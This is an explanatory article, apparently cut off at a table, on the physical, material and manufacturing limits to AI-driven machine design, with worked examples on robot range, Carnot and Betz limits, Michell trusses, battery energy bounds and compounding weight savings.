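# How far AI can improve the design of physical machines: limits of energy, materials and manufacturing

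## How a machine's design is optimised and what can limit it

Design optimisation is the search for the design that scores best on a stated goal while meeting stated constraints. Engineers use it on aircraft wings, bridges, ship hulls and electronic circuits, and a computer usually does the scoring. AI systems have begun to do parts of the work, from proposing shapes to writing the software that drives the motors. Some people expect these systems to go on to design machines far better than today's, while others expect energy, materials or manufacturing to stop them early. They disagree mostly about the point at which a search for better designs stops making progress.

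### Stating a design as a search problem

In conventional design, an engineer starts from an earlier machine or a new idea, analyses or builds it, and changes it by intuition and experience until it is good enough. Martins and Ning's textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* contrasts this with optimisation, in which the engineer writes down the whole problem beforehand and an algorithm makes the changes.

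Suppose the machine is a legged robot that has to carry parcels. The engineer picks the design variables, which are the numbers the algorithm may change: the length of the legs, the gear ratio, the mass of the battery. One full set of values, written x, is one robot. Then the engineer needs an objective, a single number that ranks any two robots. For a vehicle it could be the range, the distance it covers before the battery runs out. The constraints are conditions that any acceptable robot has to meet, such as carrying five kilograms or weighing no more than a hundred. In symbols, the task is to

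find the x that minimises J(x), with a(x) ≤ 0, b(x) = 0, and x between its lower and upper bounds.

J is the objective to be minimised (to maximise range, an engineer minimises its negative), a contains the inequality constraints ("no more than"), and b contains the equality constraints ("exactly"). *A Scoping Review on Simulation-based Design Optimization in Marine Engineering* (2024) lists regulation and safety requirements alongside physical limitations as sources of constraints, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Design Optimization* attributes most constraints to finite resources or the state of technology.

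The scores come from a simulator, a program that takes x, calculates the relevant physics and returns the range, the motor temperature and whatever else the objective and constraints need. A detailed run can take hours, so the methods in common use aim to use as few runs as possible, as *A Method of Sequential Log-Convex Programming for Engineering Design* (2022) explains. The algorithm typically stops when no nearby design is better. A quite different robot, say one on wheels, might still be better, so a finished optimisation is only weak evidence that a machine has reached its best form.

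An optimisation algorithm picks the design that scores best in simulation, even when the simulator is wrong. Martins and Ning give the example of a designer who minimises weight without setting a lower bound on thickness. The algorithm returns walls of negative thickness, because they have negative weight in the calculation. Errors in simulating friction or flexing mislead the algorithm in the same way but are harder to notice. Engineers therefore check the chosen design in a more detailed simulation, or build and test it. The sim-to-real gap is the share of designs that pass in simulation but fail when built. It can be 100%. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) built the first 15 robots that AI agents had designed for them, and all 15 failed.

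A constraint limits a design only if the best design sits right up against it, in which case engineers call the constraint active. If the parcel robot's motors run cool, permitting a higher temperature adds nothing to its range. But if the best robot already weighs the maximum hundred kilograms, raising that cap allows better designs. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the best design often lies where several active constraints meet. Loosening one of them may then gain little because the others still hold. After an optimisation run, engineers can calculate which constraints drive the design, and so where to spend their effort. Finding what limits AI-designed machines in general means identifying the active constraints on a larger scale.

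### What AI adds

Martins and Ning stress that optimisation needs human expertise, often more than the traditional process does, because somebody has to choose the variables, the objective and the constraints. AI systems are now starting to do some of this work. In *Search Hardness-Aware LLM-Based Problem Formulation for Expensive Simulation-Driven Design* (2026), a large language model (an AI system trained on text) turns written requirements into an objective and constraints that a program can run. The prompt asks the model to do more than restate the requirements as pass-or-fail checks, because such checks score a design that narrowly misses a requirement the same as one that misses it by a wide margin, which gives the search no information about how to improve the design.

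Language models also propose candidate designs. Many searches use an evolutionary algorithm, a program that changes designs at random, keeps the better ones and repeats. In a robot, a change might be an extra limb or a longer link. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robot design methods, describes work in which a language model makes the changes instead, as structured edits that a person can understand. Algorithms that generate shapes are older than language models. Topology optimisation, for example, calculates where material should go in a given space.

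A neural network trained on earlier simulator runs can predict the result of a new run in a fraction of the time. Wang and colleagues describe a further gain in speed when the simulator is differentiable, meaning that it returns slopes along with its score. The slopes show which way to move every variable and how much the score will change, so the algorithm need not try each change separately. But a learned simulator is reliable only near the designs it was trained on, and a search for much better machines moves away from those.

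AI systems write both control programs and CAD (computer-aided design) files, the digital drawings from which workshops and 3D printers make parts. A robot needs both, and a change to one can spoil the other. Co-design means optimising a robot's body and its control program together. Wang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a body, the inner loop trains a controller for it, and the body is scored by how well its best controller performs. Their example is a simulated two-legged walker whose body is described by eight numbers, the width and height of each leg segment. An evolutionary algorithm varies these numbers, and for each body a controller learns by trial and error to walk as far as possible. Even a small change in the legs can make a trained controller useless, so the controller usually has to be trained again for each body. Co-design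 therefore takes a lot of computation, which is one reason why simulations that need little computing matter so much here.

### Four kinds of limit

Some limits come from the laws of nature. A motor cannot deliver more energy than it takes in. If it already turns 90 per cent of its electricity into motion, a better design can raise its output from the same electricity by at most one ninth, whether a person or an AI produces that design.

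Other limits come from the properties of known materials. Two such properties matter for almost any machine that moves. Specific energy is the energy stored per kilogram, as in a battery, and engineers usually give it in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). Specific strength is a material's strength divided by its density. To see what specific strength does, take a rod that has to hold a load F over a length L. The rod needs a cross-section of F/σ, where σ is the stress at which the material fails. Its mass is therefore F·L·ρ/σ, with ρ the density, which is load times length divided by specific strength. No clever shaping makes the rod lighter than that, but a material with twice the specific strength halves it. (Parts that bend or buckle are more complicated, because there the shape counts too.)

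Manufacturing also limits a design. The lightest vehicle may cost too much to make, as Martins and Ning point out, and a supplier may sell a part only in certain thicknesses. Wang and colleagues note that when a method can freely add and remove limbs, the resulting design may be impossible to make. Some researchers add penalties for manufacturing time, cost and complexity to the objective. Optimisation studies seldom do this, largely because these factors are hard to quantify.

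The remaining limit is how many designs anyone can search and test. In Nehme and colleagues' benchmark, the AI agents could use 132 types of standard part, which by a rough count allow about 10^68 possible assemblies of only 25 pieces. A computer that had checked a billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered about one in 10^41. The whole study ran 16,427 simulations. Checking every assembly is impossible, so the result depends on how good the guesses are. Physical testing is even slower. The researchers spent an estimated 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing 135 robots, a little under two hours each, and those were small machines made from snap-together parts.

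Of these limits, only the laws of nature are permanent. A new alloy or battery chemistry shifts the limit set by materials, although the physics of chemical bonds caps what any new material can do. 3D printers make shapes that a milling machine cannot. Faster computers and better guesses about which designs to try widen the search. Such shifts tend to come in jumps. According to Physics World, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil sees technologies growing fast when new materials or designs arrive and then levelling off, sometimes for a long time.

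*The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) argues that limits derived from well-established physical law are much more reliable than past forecasts that food or natural resources would run short, which failed because people innovated their way around the shortage. Vinding still leaves a little room for doubt about the physical limits. His argument seems right, and it also implies that a forecast that a machine can never improve needs a physical law to support it. Many such forecasts are based only on today's materials.

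A limit that can move may still hold for decades. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which is about AI systems and computer chips, makes the related point that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, because of diminishing returns or regulation. Two terms are useful for describing how far a machine can improve, separately from how quickly. A physical bound is a value that no design can pass, because of a law of nature or the properties of a given material. Headroom is the gap between that bound and a machine's current performance.

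### A worked example: how far a robot can go on one charge

The parcel robot's range shows how these limits mix in a single number. Let the robot have mass m, and let the battery make up a share f of it. If the battery's specific energy is e, the robot carries f·m·e of energy. The cost of transport, c, is the energy a moving machine uses divided by its weight times the distance covered, so travelling a distance R costs c·m·g·R, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The robot stops when the two are equal:

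R = f·e/(c·g)

The mass has cancelled out. A robot twice as heavy, with the same proportions and the same cost of transport, goes exactly as far.

A legged robot might have f = 0.2, e = 250 Wh/kg and c = 0.5. Good lithium-ion cells hold about 250 Wh/kg, and a person walking at an easy pace has a c of roughly 0.34, so 0.5 is decent for a machine on legs. One watt-hour is 3,600 joules, so the battery supplies 180,000 joules for each kilogram of robot. Moving each kilogram one metre takes 0.5 × 9.81, or about 4.9 joules, so the range is about 37 km.

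The designer can raise f, the battery's share of the total mass, by adding more battery, but the total mass grows too. If a 100 kg robot carries 20 kg of battery and the designer adds another 20 kg, f rises only to a third, and the range increases to 61 km instead of doubling to 73 km. A robot made entirely of battery would have a range of about 183 km. Materials with higher specific strength also help, because a lighter frame leaves more of the mass for the battery.

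The designer has the most freedom with the cost of transport, c, which depends on the choice of wheels or legs, the gearing, the gait and the speed. On level ground, c has no physical lower limit above zero, because moving a weight horizontally doesn't change its potential energy. The machine loses energy to friction, impacts, air resistance and its own electronics. The electronics can add a lot to c on a slow machine. A steady draw of P watts adds P/(m·g·v) at speed v, so 200 watts of computing on the 100 kg robot adds about 0.2 at 1 m/s and about 1.0 at 0.2 m/s.

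A real humanoid had a much shorter range than the 37 km in the example. Sandia's *WANDERER Energy Performance Data Summary and Projections* (2015) records a 91 kg robot walking one kilometre in 90 minutes with a cost of transport of 2.74, which gives a projected range of 3.46 km on its full 2,350 Wh battery. WANDERER carried about half as much energy per kilogram of robot as the example assumes, and its cost of transport was more than five times as high. Most of the shortfall therefore came from c, which better design could reduce without a new battery. Similarly, Xiao's *Energy considerations for wheeled mobile robots operating on a single battery discharge* found that a small wheeled robot could cover 17 km on a 1.12 kg battery if its other systems used almost no power, because driving took only a small fraction of the energy.

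Battery chemistry sets the specific energy e, so a designer can only choose among the cells on sale. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands*, a trade article, cites theoretical figures near 400 Wh/kg, and up to 1,079 Wh/kg with advanced catalysts, for zinc-air and other experimental batteries. With those figures, the example robot would travel 59 km and 158 km. But theoretical figures overstate what a finished battery holds, and these cells are still sensitive to humidity, wear out after few charges and are hard to make in quantity. GlobalSpec expects lithium-ion to remain the first choice for humanoids.

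### The question and three answers

Forecasts of explosive growth depend on how much better machines could become if AI systems took over their design, and on which limit would stop the improvement. Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* argues against the view that AI systems better than people at thinking will go on to double the economy in months or weeks. An economy can hardly double that fast unless its machines improve or multiply at a similar pace.

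Vinding (2021) argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many technologies can improve only marginally because physics leaves little to gain. He cites pumps and motors, which are around 90 per cent efficient, as Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) had before him. A commenter replied that such examples were cherry-picked and that much remains to be gained, since most technologies, from heat pumps to rock crushing, run far below their limits. *When Bits Hit Atoms* represents a third view, that building and testing limit progress first, because new hardware takes time to make and try out and supply chains take time to deliver, however good the design.

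## The case that physics and materials leave little to gain

People who expect little from better design usually begin with efficiency, the share of the energy entering a machine that comes out in a useful form. The physicist Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses of energy. Vinding cites pumps, motors and solar panels as examples. The best panels convert more than 40 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them, so even a perfect panel would deliver less than two and a half times as much power. Vinding writes that many technologies have reached "the ceiling of hard physical limits".

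Vaclav Smil bases his low expectations on history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, he argues that computer chips, whose density grew by about 46 per cent a year for decades, have given people unjustified hopes for other technologies. He calculates that steam turbogenerators, which turn heat into electricity in power stations, became about 1.5 per cent more efficient each year during the twentieth century. New American cars went 2.5 per cent further on a gallon each year between 1973 and 2014, and steelmakers cut their energy use per tonne by 1.7 per cent a year between 1950 and 2010. Most gains in energy, materials and transport fall between 1.5 and 3 per cent a year.

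The two arguments are stronger together. Smil's rate for indoor lighting, 2.6 per cent a year, implies that lamps gave about thirty times as much light per watt in 2014 as in 1881. Murphy estimates that LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. At Smil's rate, lighting would reach that limit in a little over forty years, and faster design would only bring the date forward.

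### Machines that convert energy

A motor that is 95 per cent efficient can gain at most 5.3 per cent in output from the same input. Chains of machines leave more room for improvement because their losses compound. If a robot's power electronics are 97 per cent efficient and its motor and gearbox are each 90 per cent efficient, 79 per cent of the battery's energy reaches the leg. Making all three perfectly efficient would increase that amount by 27 per cent.

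Engines that run on heat face a lower ceiling, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot found in 1824. An engine takes heat Q_h from something hot at temperature T_h, turns part of it into work W, and releases the rest, Q_c, into surroundings at temperature T_c. (Both temperatures count from absolute zero, in kelvin.) Heat carries entropy with it, an amount equal to the heat divided by the temperature, and by the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can never fall. The entropy going out, Q_c/T_c, must therefore be at least as large as the entropy coming in, Q_h/T_h. Since W = Q_h − Q_c, it follows that

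W/Q_h ≤ 1 − T_c/T_h.

With steam at 600 °C (873 K) and surroundings at 27 °C (300 K), an engine can turn at most 66 per cent of the heat into work. The limit depends only on these two temperatures, so it applies to pistons, turbines and engines nobody has thought of yet.

Wind turbines have a ceiling of their own. A rotor that took all the energy out of the wind would bring the air to a standstill, and the stationary air would block any more from arriving. The German physicist Albert Betz worked out the best compromise around 1920. Suppose the wind has slowed by a fraction a when it reaches the rotor. Conservation of momentum then requires that it slow by 2a in total, far behind the rotor. Each kilogram of air gives up a share 1 − (1 − 2a)², or 4a(1 − a), of its kinetic energy, and the amount of air passing through shrinks in proportion to 1 − a. The rotor therefore captures

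4a(1 − a)²

of the energy in a stream of undisturbed wind as wide as itself. This is largest when a is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59 per cent.

### The lightest structure

The simplest limit on weight comes from the rod formula, ρFL/σ (density times load times length, divided by strength). Suppose a steel rod holds a load of 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a heavy adult, one metre below a ceiling. If the steel has a strength of 1 GPa (a billion newtons per square metre), the rod needs a cross-section of one square millimetre and weighs 7.9 grams.

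Few loads hang straight down from a strong support. A robot's arm or an aircraft's wing sticks out sideways, and designers can support it with endless arrangements of struts. In 1904 the Australian engineer A. G. M. Michell showed how to find the least weight that any such frame can have. If every bar works at its full strength, in tension or compression, then bar i weighs ρ|F_i|L_i/σ, where ρ is the material's density, σ its strength, F_i the force in the bar and L_i the bar's length. The lightest frame therefore has the smallest sum of |F_i|L_i over all its bars. *Michell-Prager type truss structures constructed from integrable discrete power function* (2026) points out that this turns a problem about materials into one about geometry alone.

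Suppose a bracket has to hold 1,000 newtons one metre out from a wall. An obvious design has two bars that run from the load back to the wall at 45 degrees, one sloping up and the other down. Each bar is 1.41 metres long and carries 707 newtons, so force times length adds up to 2,000 newton-metres for the two bars, and the bracket weighs 15.8 grams in the same steel.

Michell's method answers this without examining any other frame. It uses an imaginary displacement in which every point in space shifts downwards by a tiny amount, 2ε times its distance from the wall. A bar at 45 degrees then changes length by a fraction ε, and a bar at any other angle by less. The load moves down by 2ε metres and does 2,000ε joules of work. In any frame that is in balance, this work must equal the sum over all the bars of each bar's force times its change in length. That total can be at most ε times the sum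 of |F_i|L_i, so the sum of |F_i|L_i is at least 2,000 newton-metres for every possible frame. The two-bar bracket meets this minimum, so no frame can be lighter.

When the bracket may touch only a small patch of the wall, the best frame is more elaborate, a net of curved members that cross at right angles. *On the forces that cable webs under tension can support* (2018) explains that problems of this kind generally have no best solution with a finite number of bars. The optimiser can always add more bars, bringing the structure closer to a continuous web, but each addition saves less material than the one before.

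Replacing bars with free-form shapes, such as those that topology optimisation produces, doesn't help much for flat structures. *Michell trusses in two dimensions as a Gamma-limit of optimal design problems* (2017) proves that the search for the stiffest flat shape of a given weight turns into Michell's problem as the weight becomes very small. Three dimensions are more complicated, according to *Shape optimization of light structures and the vanishing mass conjecture* (2021), because the problem involves thin plates as well as bars.

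Many parts have to be stiff as well as strong. A robot arm that bends under its load will miss its target long before it breaks. Engineers often lighten such parts with foams or printed lattices, and in 1963 Zvi Hashin and Shmuel Shtrikman derived an upper bound on how stiff these porous materials can be. It covers isotropic materials, meaning those that are equally stiff in every direction. If the solid narrows by a third of the proportion by which it stretches, as aluminium roughly does, the bound on its stiffness under pulling simplifies to

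E/E_s ≤ d/(2 − d),

where E is the stiffness of the porous material, E_s that of the solid, and d the share of the volume that is solid. A lattice that is 10 per cent solid can have at most 5.3 per cent of the solid's stiffness. The same amount of metal in straight rods along the direction of the load would have 10 per cent. Being stiff in all directions costs nearly half the stiffness, and no internal pattern of an ordinary isotropic solid can win it back.

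### Energy in a kilogram

Batteries and fuels store energy in chemical bonds, and the strength of those bonds caps the energy that a kilogram can hold. When atoms rearrange themselves, each electron that changes place releases at most a few electronvolts (one electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). The atoms also have mass. For a battery, this gives

e = 26,800 × n × V/M watt-hours per kilogram,

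where n is the number of electrons that each unit of reacting material sends round the circuit, V is the voltage, and M is the mass of the unit on a scale where a hydrogen atom weighs about 1. The designer wants a high voltage from light atoms, and the periodic table has few candidates. Lithium and fluorine, one of the most energetic pairs for its weight, give one electron at about 6.1 volts for a mass of 26. That comes to about 6,300 Wh/kg before counting the casing, the wiring or anything else a working battery needs.

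Do the Math's *Battery Performance Deficit Disorder* (2012) compares energy per kilogram and concludes that batteries will never rival fossil fuels. It lists petrol at 13,800 Wh/kg and the lithium-ion cells of the time at 120 to 180. The comparison unfairly favours petrol, because an engine takes its oxygen from the air while a sealed battery carries everything it needs. Burning a kilogram of petrol uses about 3.5 kilograms of oxygen, and if the car had to carry that too, petrol's figure would fall to around 3,100 Wh/kg.

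Do the Math notes that mechanical storage holds even less energy per kilogram. Lifting a kilogram by 100 metres stores 0.27 watt-hours. A thin spinning hoop can store at most σ/2ρ per kilogram before it breaks, which is 18 Wh/kg for the 1 GPa steel. That limit also comes from chemical bonds, which hold the steel together. Nuclear fuel can exceed the chemical limit, but a reactor with its shielding is far too heavy for a walking robot.

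### Why the gains shrink, and why intelligence does not help

Suppose each round of engineering halves the energy a machine wastes. A machine that starts at 80 per cent efficiency goes to 90, then 95, then 97.5. Its output from the same input rises by 12.5 per cent in the first round, 5.6 per cent in the second and 2.6 per cent in the third. All later rounds together can add only another 2.6 per cent. Each round also tends to cost more than the last. For example, halving the resistance of a motor's windings by thickening the wire takes twice as much copper, and the motor must have room for it.

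Early machines could improve so much because they were so inefficient. Smil (2017), in *Energy and Civilization*, puts early steam locomotives below 5 per cent efficiency, the first thermal power stations below 10 and the first incandescent lamps below 2. He estimates that the world used energy at no more than 20 per cent efficiency in 1900. Burning natural gas is now commonly more than 90 per cent efficient. In *Moore's Curse*, Smil calculates that the efficiency of power stations rose by 1.8 per cent a year between the steam turbogenerators of 1900 and the combined-cycle plants of 2000, which use both gas and steam turbines. At that rate, efficiency increases about sixfold in a century. A plant that is already more than 17 per cent efficient cannot improve that much, because its efficiency would have to exceed 100 per cent.

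Replacing technologies before they reach their limits does not allow endless improvement if the same physical limit applies to their successors. Murphy gives the example of lighting, which went from candles to gas lamps, incandescent bulbs, fluorescent tubes and LEDs. Each new lamp was more efficient than the last, but the limit on the efficiency of white light is the same for all of them, and a historical trend of tenfold improvement per century would reach it before 2100.

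Intelligence cannot move a bound, because a bound covers every possible design. An optimisation algorithm has to try designs, and an AI system may guess much better than a person which ones to try. But Michell's proof for the bracket applies to all designs, including those that no one has drawn, so an AI system a thousand times better at searching still could not get the bracket below 15.8 grams. Better designers can reach a bound sooner or get closer to it. Even Forethought, which takes very fast AI progress seriously, accepts a version of this for AI itself, expecting software, chip technology and chip production each to level off at some effective limit.

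This part of the case seems right. It is hard to rebut for machines built to convert energy, but much weaker for machines with other purposes.

### Where the bounds leave room

Users of an electric motor often care more about how much torque (turning force) it can sustain than about its efficiency. Torque is proportional to the current through the motor's windings, while the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. Too much heat destroys the insulation, so heat limits the torque that a motor can sustain. If a motor turns 100 watts into 95 watts of motion and 5 watts of heat, all of it in the windings, halving their resistance raises the efficiency only from 95 per cent to a little over 97. But it also halves the heat at the same torque, so the motor can take 41 per cent more current, and deliver 41 per cent more torque, before it gets as hot as before. A robot that holds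 a bag still at arm's length does no mechanical work, so the efficiency of its motors is zero and only their heat matters.

A motor's torque is also limited, because iron can carry only so much magnetism and copper has a fixed resistance at a given temperature. But an efficiency of 95 per cent is not evidence that a motor is near those limits.

Betz's limit has a similar gap. It caps the share of the wind's energy that a rotor can capture, but a wind farm's owner wants cheap electricity. Blades twice as long sweep four times the area. The energy in the wind also grows with the cube of its speed, so a taller tower that reaches wind that is 25 per cent faster nearly doubles the output, with no change in the rotor's efficiency.

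The minimum weight of a bar is exact for pulling but far too low for pushing, because thin bars buckle. A solid steel rod one metre long, free to pivot at its ends, has to be about 10 millimetres thick to push with 1,000 newtons without buckling, and it weighs 630 grams. A steel tube 20 millimetres across, with walls 0.16 millimetres thick, can push as hard and weighs 80 grams. That saves seven-eighths of the weight, but the tube is still ten times as heavy as the 7.9-gram bound. Better design may not remove that difference, because the bound ignores buckling. Michell's bound also ignores buckling, as well as joints and metal fatigue, so the gap between a real frame and its bound overstates how much weight better design could save.

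The Hashin–Shtrikman bound limits the stiffness of a material, but a designer usually wants a stiff part, and a part's stiffness also depends on its shape. A flat panel's resistance to bending grows with the cube of its thickness. If a designer replaces a solid panel with foam that is 10 per cent solid and ten times as thick, the weight stays the same. The foam has at most 5.3 per cent of the solid's stiffness, but at that bound the thicker panel is about 53 times as hard to bend.

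Bounds also depend on assumptions that a designer may be able to change, so a bound quoted without its conditions can mislead. The usual derivation of the Hashin–Shtrikman bound assumes that the solid itself is equally stiff in all directions. In *Isotropic Metamaterial Stiffness Beyond Hashin-Shtrikman Upper Bound*, Singh and Lai (2024) modelled a lattice of plates that is stiffer in some directions than in others, made from a solid with the opposite bias. The two biases cancel, so the result is equally stiff in every direction, and its stiffness exceeds the bound. This worked for only one of the three plate lattices they tried, and that one needs a solid whose properties closely resemble those of a single crystal of nickel. Their evidence comes from calculations and simulations, and a printer that lays down perfect crystals in the right orientation would be hard to build.

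Carnot's limit is likewise conditional, because it depends on the temperature at which the engine takes in heat. Raising that temperature from 600 °C to 1,500 °C raises the limit from 66 to 83 per cent, and the main obstacle is making parts that can survive the heat. Carnot's limit doesn't apply to fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without first turning it into heat, but they have their own limit, about 83 per cent for hydrogen at room temperature.

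A change of material can matter far more than any of this. A carbon-fibre composite with a strength of 2.5 GPa and a density of 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre would carry the hanging load with 0.64 grams, about a twelfth of the steel rod's weight. The differences between batteries are even larger. The cobalt-oxide cells in early laptops send half an electron round the circuit, at roughly 3.8 volts, for every 134 atomic mass units of reactants, which caps them at about 380 Wh/kg however well they are designed. The cap for lithium and fluorine is more than sixteen times higher. The storage argument is therefore strong when applied to improvements in today's cells, but weak when applied to a different chemistry, unless nobody can make one work. Do the Math also expects little from lithium–air batteries because of enormous practical difficulties, but that is a judgement about chemistry and engineering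 rather than a physical law.

AI most directly threatens the part of the case that rests on Smil's growth rates, which reflect what engineers achieved with the people, money and tools they had. Even at 2.5 per cent a year, the average new American car's fuel economy still rose from 13.5 to 37 miles per gallon in 41 years. If AI systems could do the same work in five years, the rate would be about 22 per cent a year, and no law of physics would prevent that.

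Smil's most striking example of a plateau, the speed of travel between continents, also reflects cost rather than a physical limit. That speed rose from 35 km/h on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 km/h on the Boeing 707 in 1958, and it has barely changed since. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so it burned far more fuel per passenger, and too few people would pay for the extra speed.

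## The case that much better machines remain to be designed

People who expect large gains think AI will speed up engineering itself, and that motors and pumps, which have little room left to improve, are a poor guide to machines in general. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they call their piece a rough research note. They think the amount of physical work machines can do might eventually double every few days or weeks.

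Some of this growth would come from making more of today's machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that, even without new technology, a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Cutting that doubling time to a week would take machines that are far quicker and cheaper to make than today's, so that part of the forecast depends on better design.

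### Three stages

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and advising each worker in real time. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Bringing everyone closer to those levels and moving office workers into manual jobs might raise physical output about tenfold, even with no improvement in machines.

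In the second stage, robots and other machinery take over all physical work, including making more robots. A whole network of factories, rather than any single robot, would reproduce itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make other parts. Many of the first robots would be shaped like humans because existing equipment fits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect large gains in efficiency once designers can drop that requirement.

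The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines assemble a very wide range of structures. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill call it atomically precise manufacturing.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that the human body shows that human-level physical abilities are possible, and that evolution, as a blind search process, is unlikely to have reached the physical limit. Some animals and specialised robots already outperform people at particular tasks. Davidson and Hadshar don't offer designs for the machines of the second and third stages.

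### A machine with a millionfold headroom

Computer chips are the best example of a machine far from its physical bound. Forethought's essay on effective physical limits estimates how far by using a result of the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to zero whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. The cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). By the second law of thermodynamics, which also gives Carnot's limit, the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy. At temperature T this takes

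kT ln 2

of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One joule therefore pays for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Arithmetic erases bits because it combines two numbers into one. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers: eight because two numbers go in and one comes out, and a few more in intermediate steps. That puts the bound at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times what today's chips achieve. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed that bound.

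Most of that improvement is out of reach for now. The essay cites an estimate by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that current chipmaking has room for about a 200-fold improvement. The remaining factor of 15,000 would need a technology that nobody has yet.

Even the 200-fold improvement would matter for other machines. Suppose walking contributes 0.5 to the parcel robot's cost of transport, and 200 watts of computing at 1 m/s adds 0.2, which gives it a range of 26 km. With chips 200 times as efficient, the same computing takes one watt, and the range rises to nearly 37 km with the same motors, legs and battery. This assumes that nobody uses the better chips to run a bigger program.

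Forethought expects a much larger improvement in AI software, by a factor of around 10¹³. It compares the computation needed to train a future AI system with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, which gives a factor of 10⁵, and then multiplies this by a rough allowance for ways in which the brain itself falls short. The allowance is the larger and less certain part, and the total could be anywhere from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷. Better software would make AI a better designer but wouldn't change the physical limits of a motor or a strut, so these numbers are not evidence that machines in general could improve a millionfold.

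### Designs that nobody has tried

For most machines, the argument for large gains starts with the fact that people have examined very few of the possible designs. Nehme and colleagues could simulate only a tiny fraction of the robots that their kit allowed. Industries have searched for far longer, but mostly near designs that already worked, as most optimisation algorithms do.

Nearly all existing machines are also built for people to use. Binder points out that factories need so much dexterity because their processes were designed for workers with hands. A drill has a grip and a trigger because someone has to hold it, but a robot arm could carry the drill directly. An excavator has to carry a cab, a seat, windows and a heater for its operator. Removing the operator removes these constraints, and the best possible design improves wherever one of them was limiting it.

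A large design space may still contain few good designs. Infinitely many frames could do the job of Michell's bracket, but none is lighter than the obvious two-bar frame.

The gain from a wider search depends on how the quality of possible designs is distributed. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve. The best of a thousand random tries will typically score a little over three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average. The best of a billion will score about six above it, so a million times as many tries gives less than twice the lead.

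But if a few designs are far better than all the others, searching helps much more. Suppose that designs with twice the score are eight times as rare, however high the score. Then trying a million times as many designs makes the best score a hundred times as high. Physical limits cap the score somewhere, which is why the same amount of searching may transform a young technology and do almost nothing for an old one. An AI system can also learn which kinds of design tend to work, which helps it find good designs sooner than random tries would, if they exist.

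### Small improvements that compound

The case against large gains usually looks at one component at a time, and a better component often makes the rest of the machine lighter too. Take a robot that has to carry a payload P, and let the structure, battery and motors together make up a share s of its total mass M. Then M = P + sM, so

M = P/(1 − s).

If the share s is 0.80, the robot weighs 5P. If better design cuts s to 0.75, it weighs 4P, a fifth less.

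A robot that carries a 10 kg payload might weigh 50 kg including the payload, with 15 kg of structure, 15 kg of battery and 10 kg of motors. If an engineer finds a structure that does the same job with a sixth less weight, the robot becomes 2.5 kg lighter. It then needs less structure, battery and motor to carry and move itself. Shrinking those saves another 1.9 kg, which allows a further saving of 1.4 kg, and so on. The savings add up to 10 kg, so the final robot weighs 40 kg, with 10 kg of structure, 12 kg of battery and 8 kg of motors. The battery and motors became lighter although nobody improved them, and at the same cost of transport the robot uses a fifth less energy per kilometre.

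Improvements to several components compound further. If the structure's share falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the battery's from 0.30 to 0.24 and the motors' from 0.20 to 0.16, then s is 0.65 and the robot weighs less than 29 kg, a saving of more than 40 per cent. This requires a quarter more specific energy from the battery, a quarter more power per kilogram from the motors and a smaller improvement per kilogram in the structure.

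The effect is strongest in machines that carry mostly their own weight, such as legged robots and aircraft. When s is 0.50, the same five-point reduction makes the machine only 9 per cent lighter.

Compounding saves less weight when some parts, such as cameras and computers, don't shrink with the rest of the robot. If 5 kg of the original 50 consists of such parts, the lighter structure brings the robot down to about 43 kg instead of 40. Even if the structure, battery and motors weighed nothing, M could not fall below P, so a robot that starts at 5P can become at most five times lighter. Compounding also magnifies increases in s. If s turns out to be 0.85, the robot weighs 6.7P instead of 5P.

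### Experience curves

Many products have become cheaper as manufacturers made more of them. An experience curve is the observed fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units anyone has ever made. If the cost halves after every k doublings, the cost after n units is

C(n) = C₁ · n^(−1/k),

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit. Kim et al. (2025), in *Scaling Solar*, report that the price of solar power equipment has fallen by about 99.8 per cent since 1975, or by about 20 per cent with each doubling of installed capacity. That is a 500-fold fall in the price.

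Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable curve for robots. The one estimate they list, from the investment firm ARK Invest, comes without raw data, so they use figures from other sectors. Their figures for industry come from Nagy and colleagues (2013), and those for the whole economy, chips and farming from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). The third column below is 1 − 2^(−1/k), where k is the value in the second column.

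| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost (k) | Fall in cost per doubling | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | research spending |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | research spending |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% | research spending |
| Hardware industries | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | output |
| Energy industries | 2–10 | 7–29% | output |
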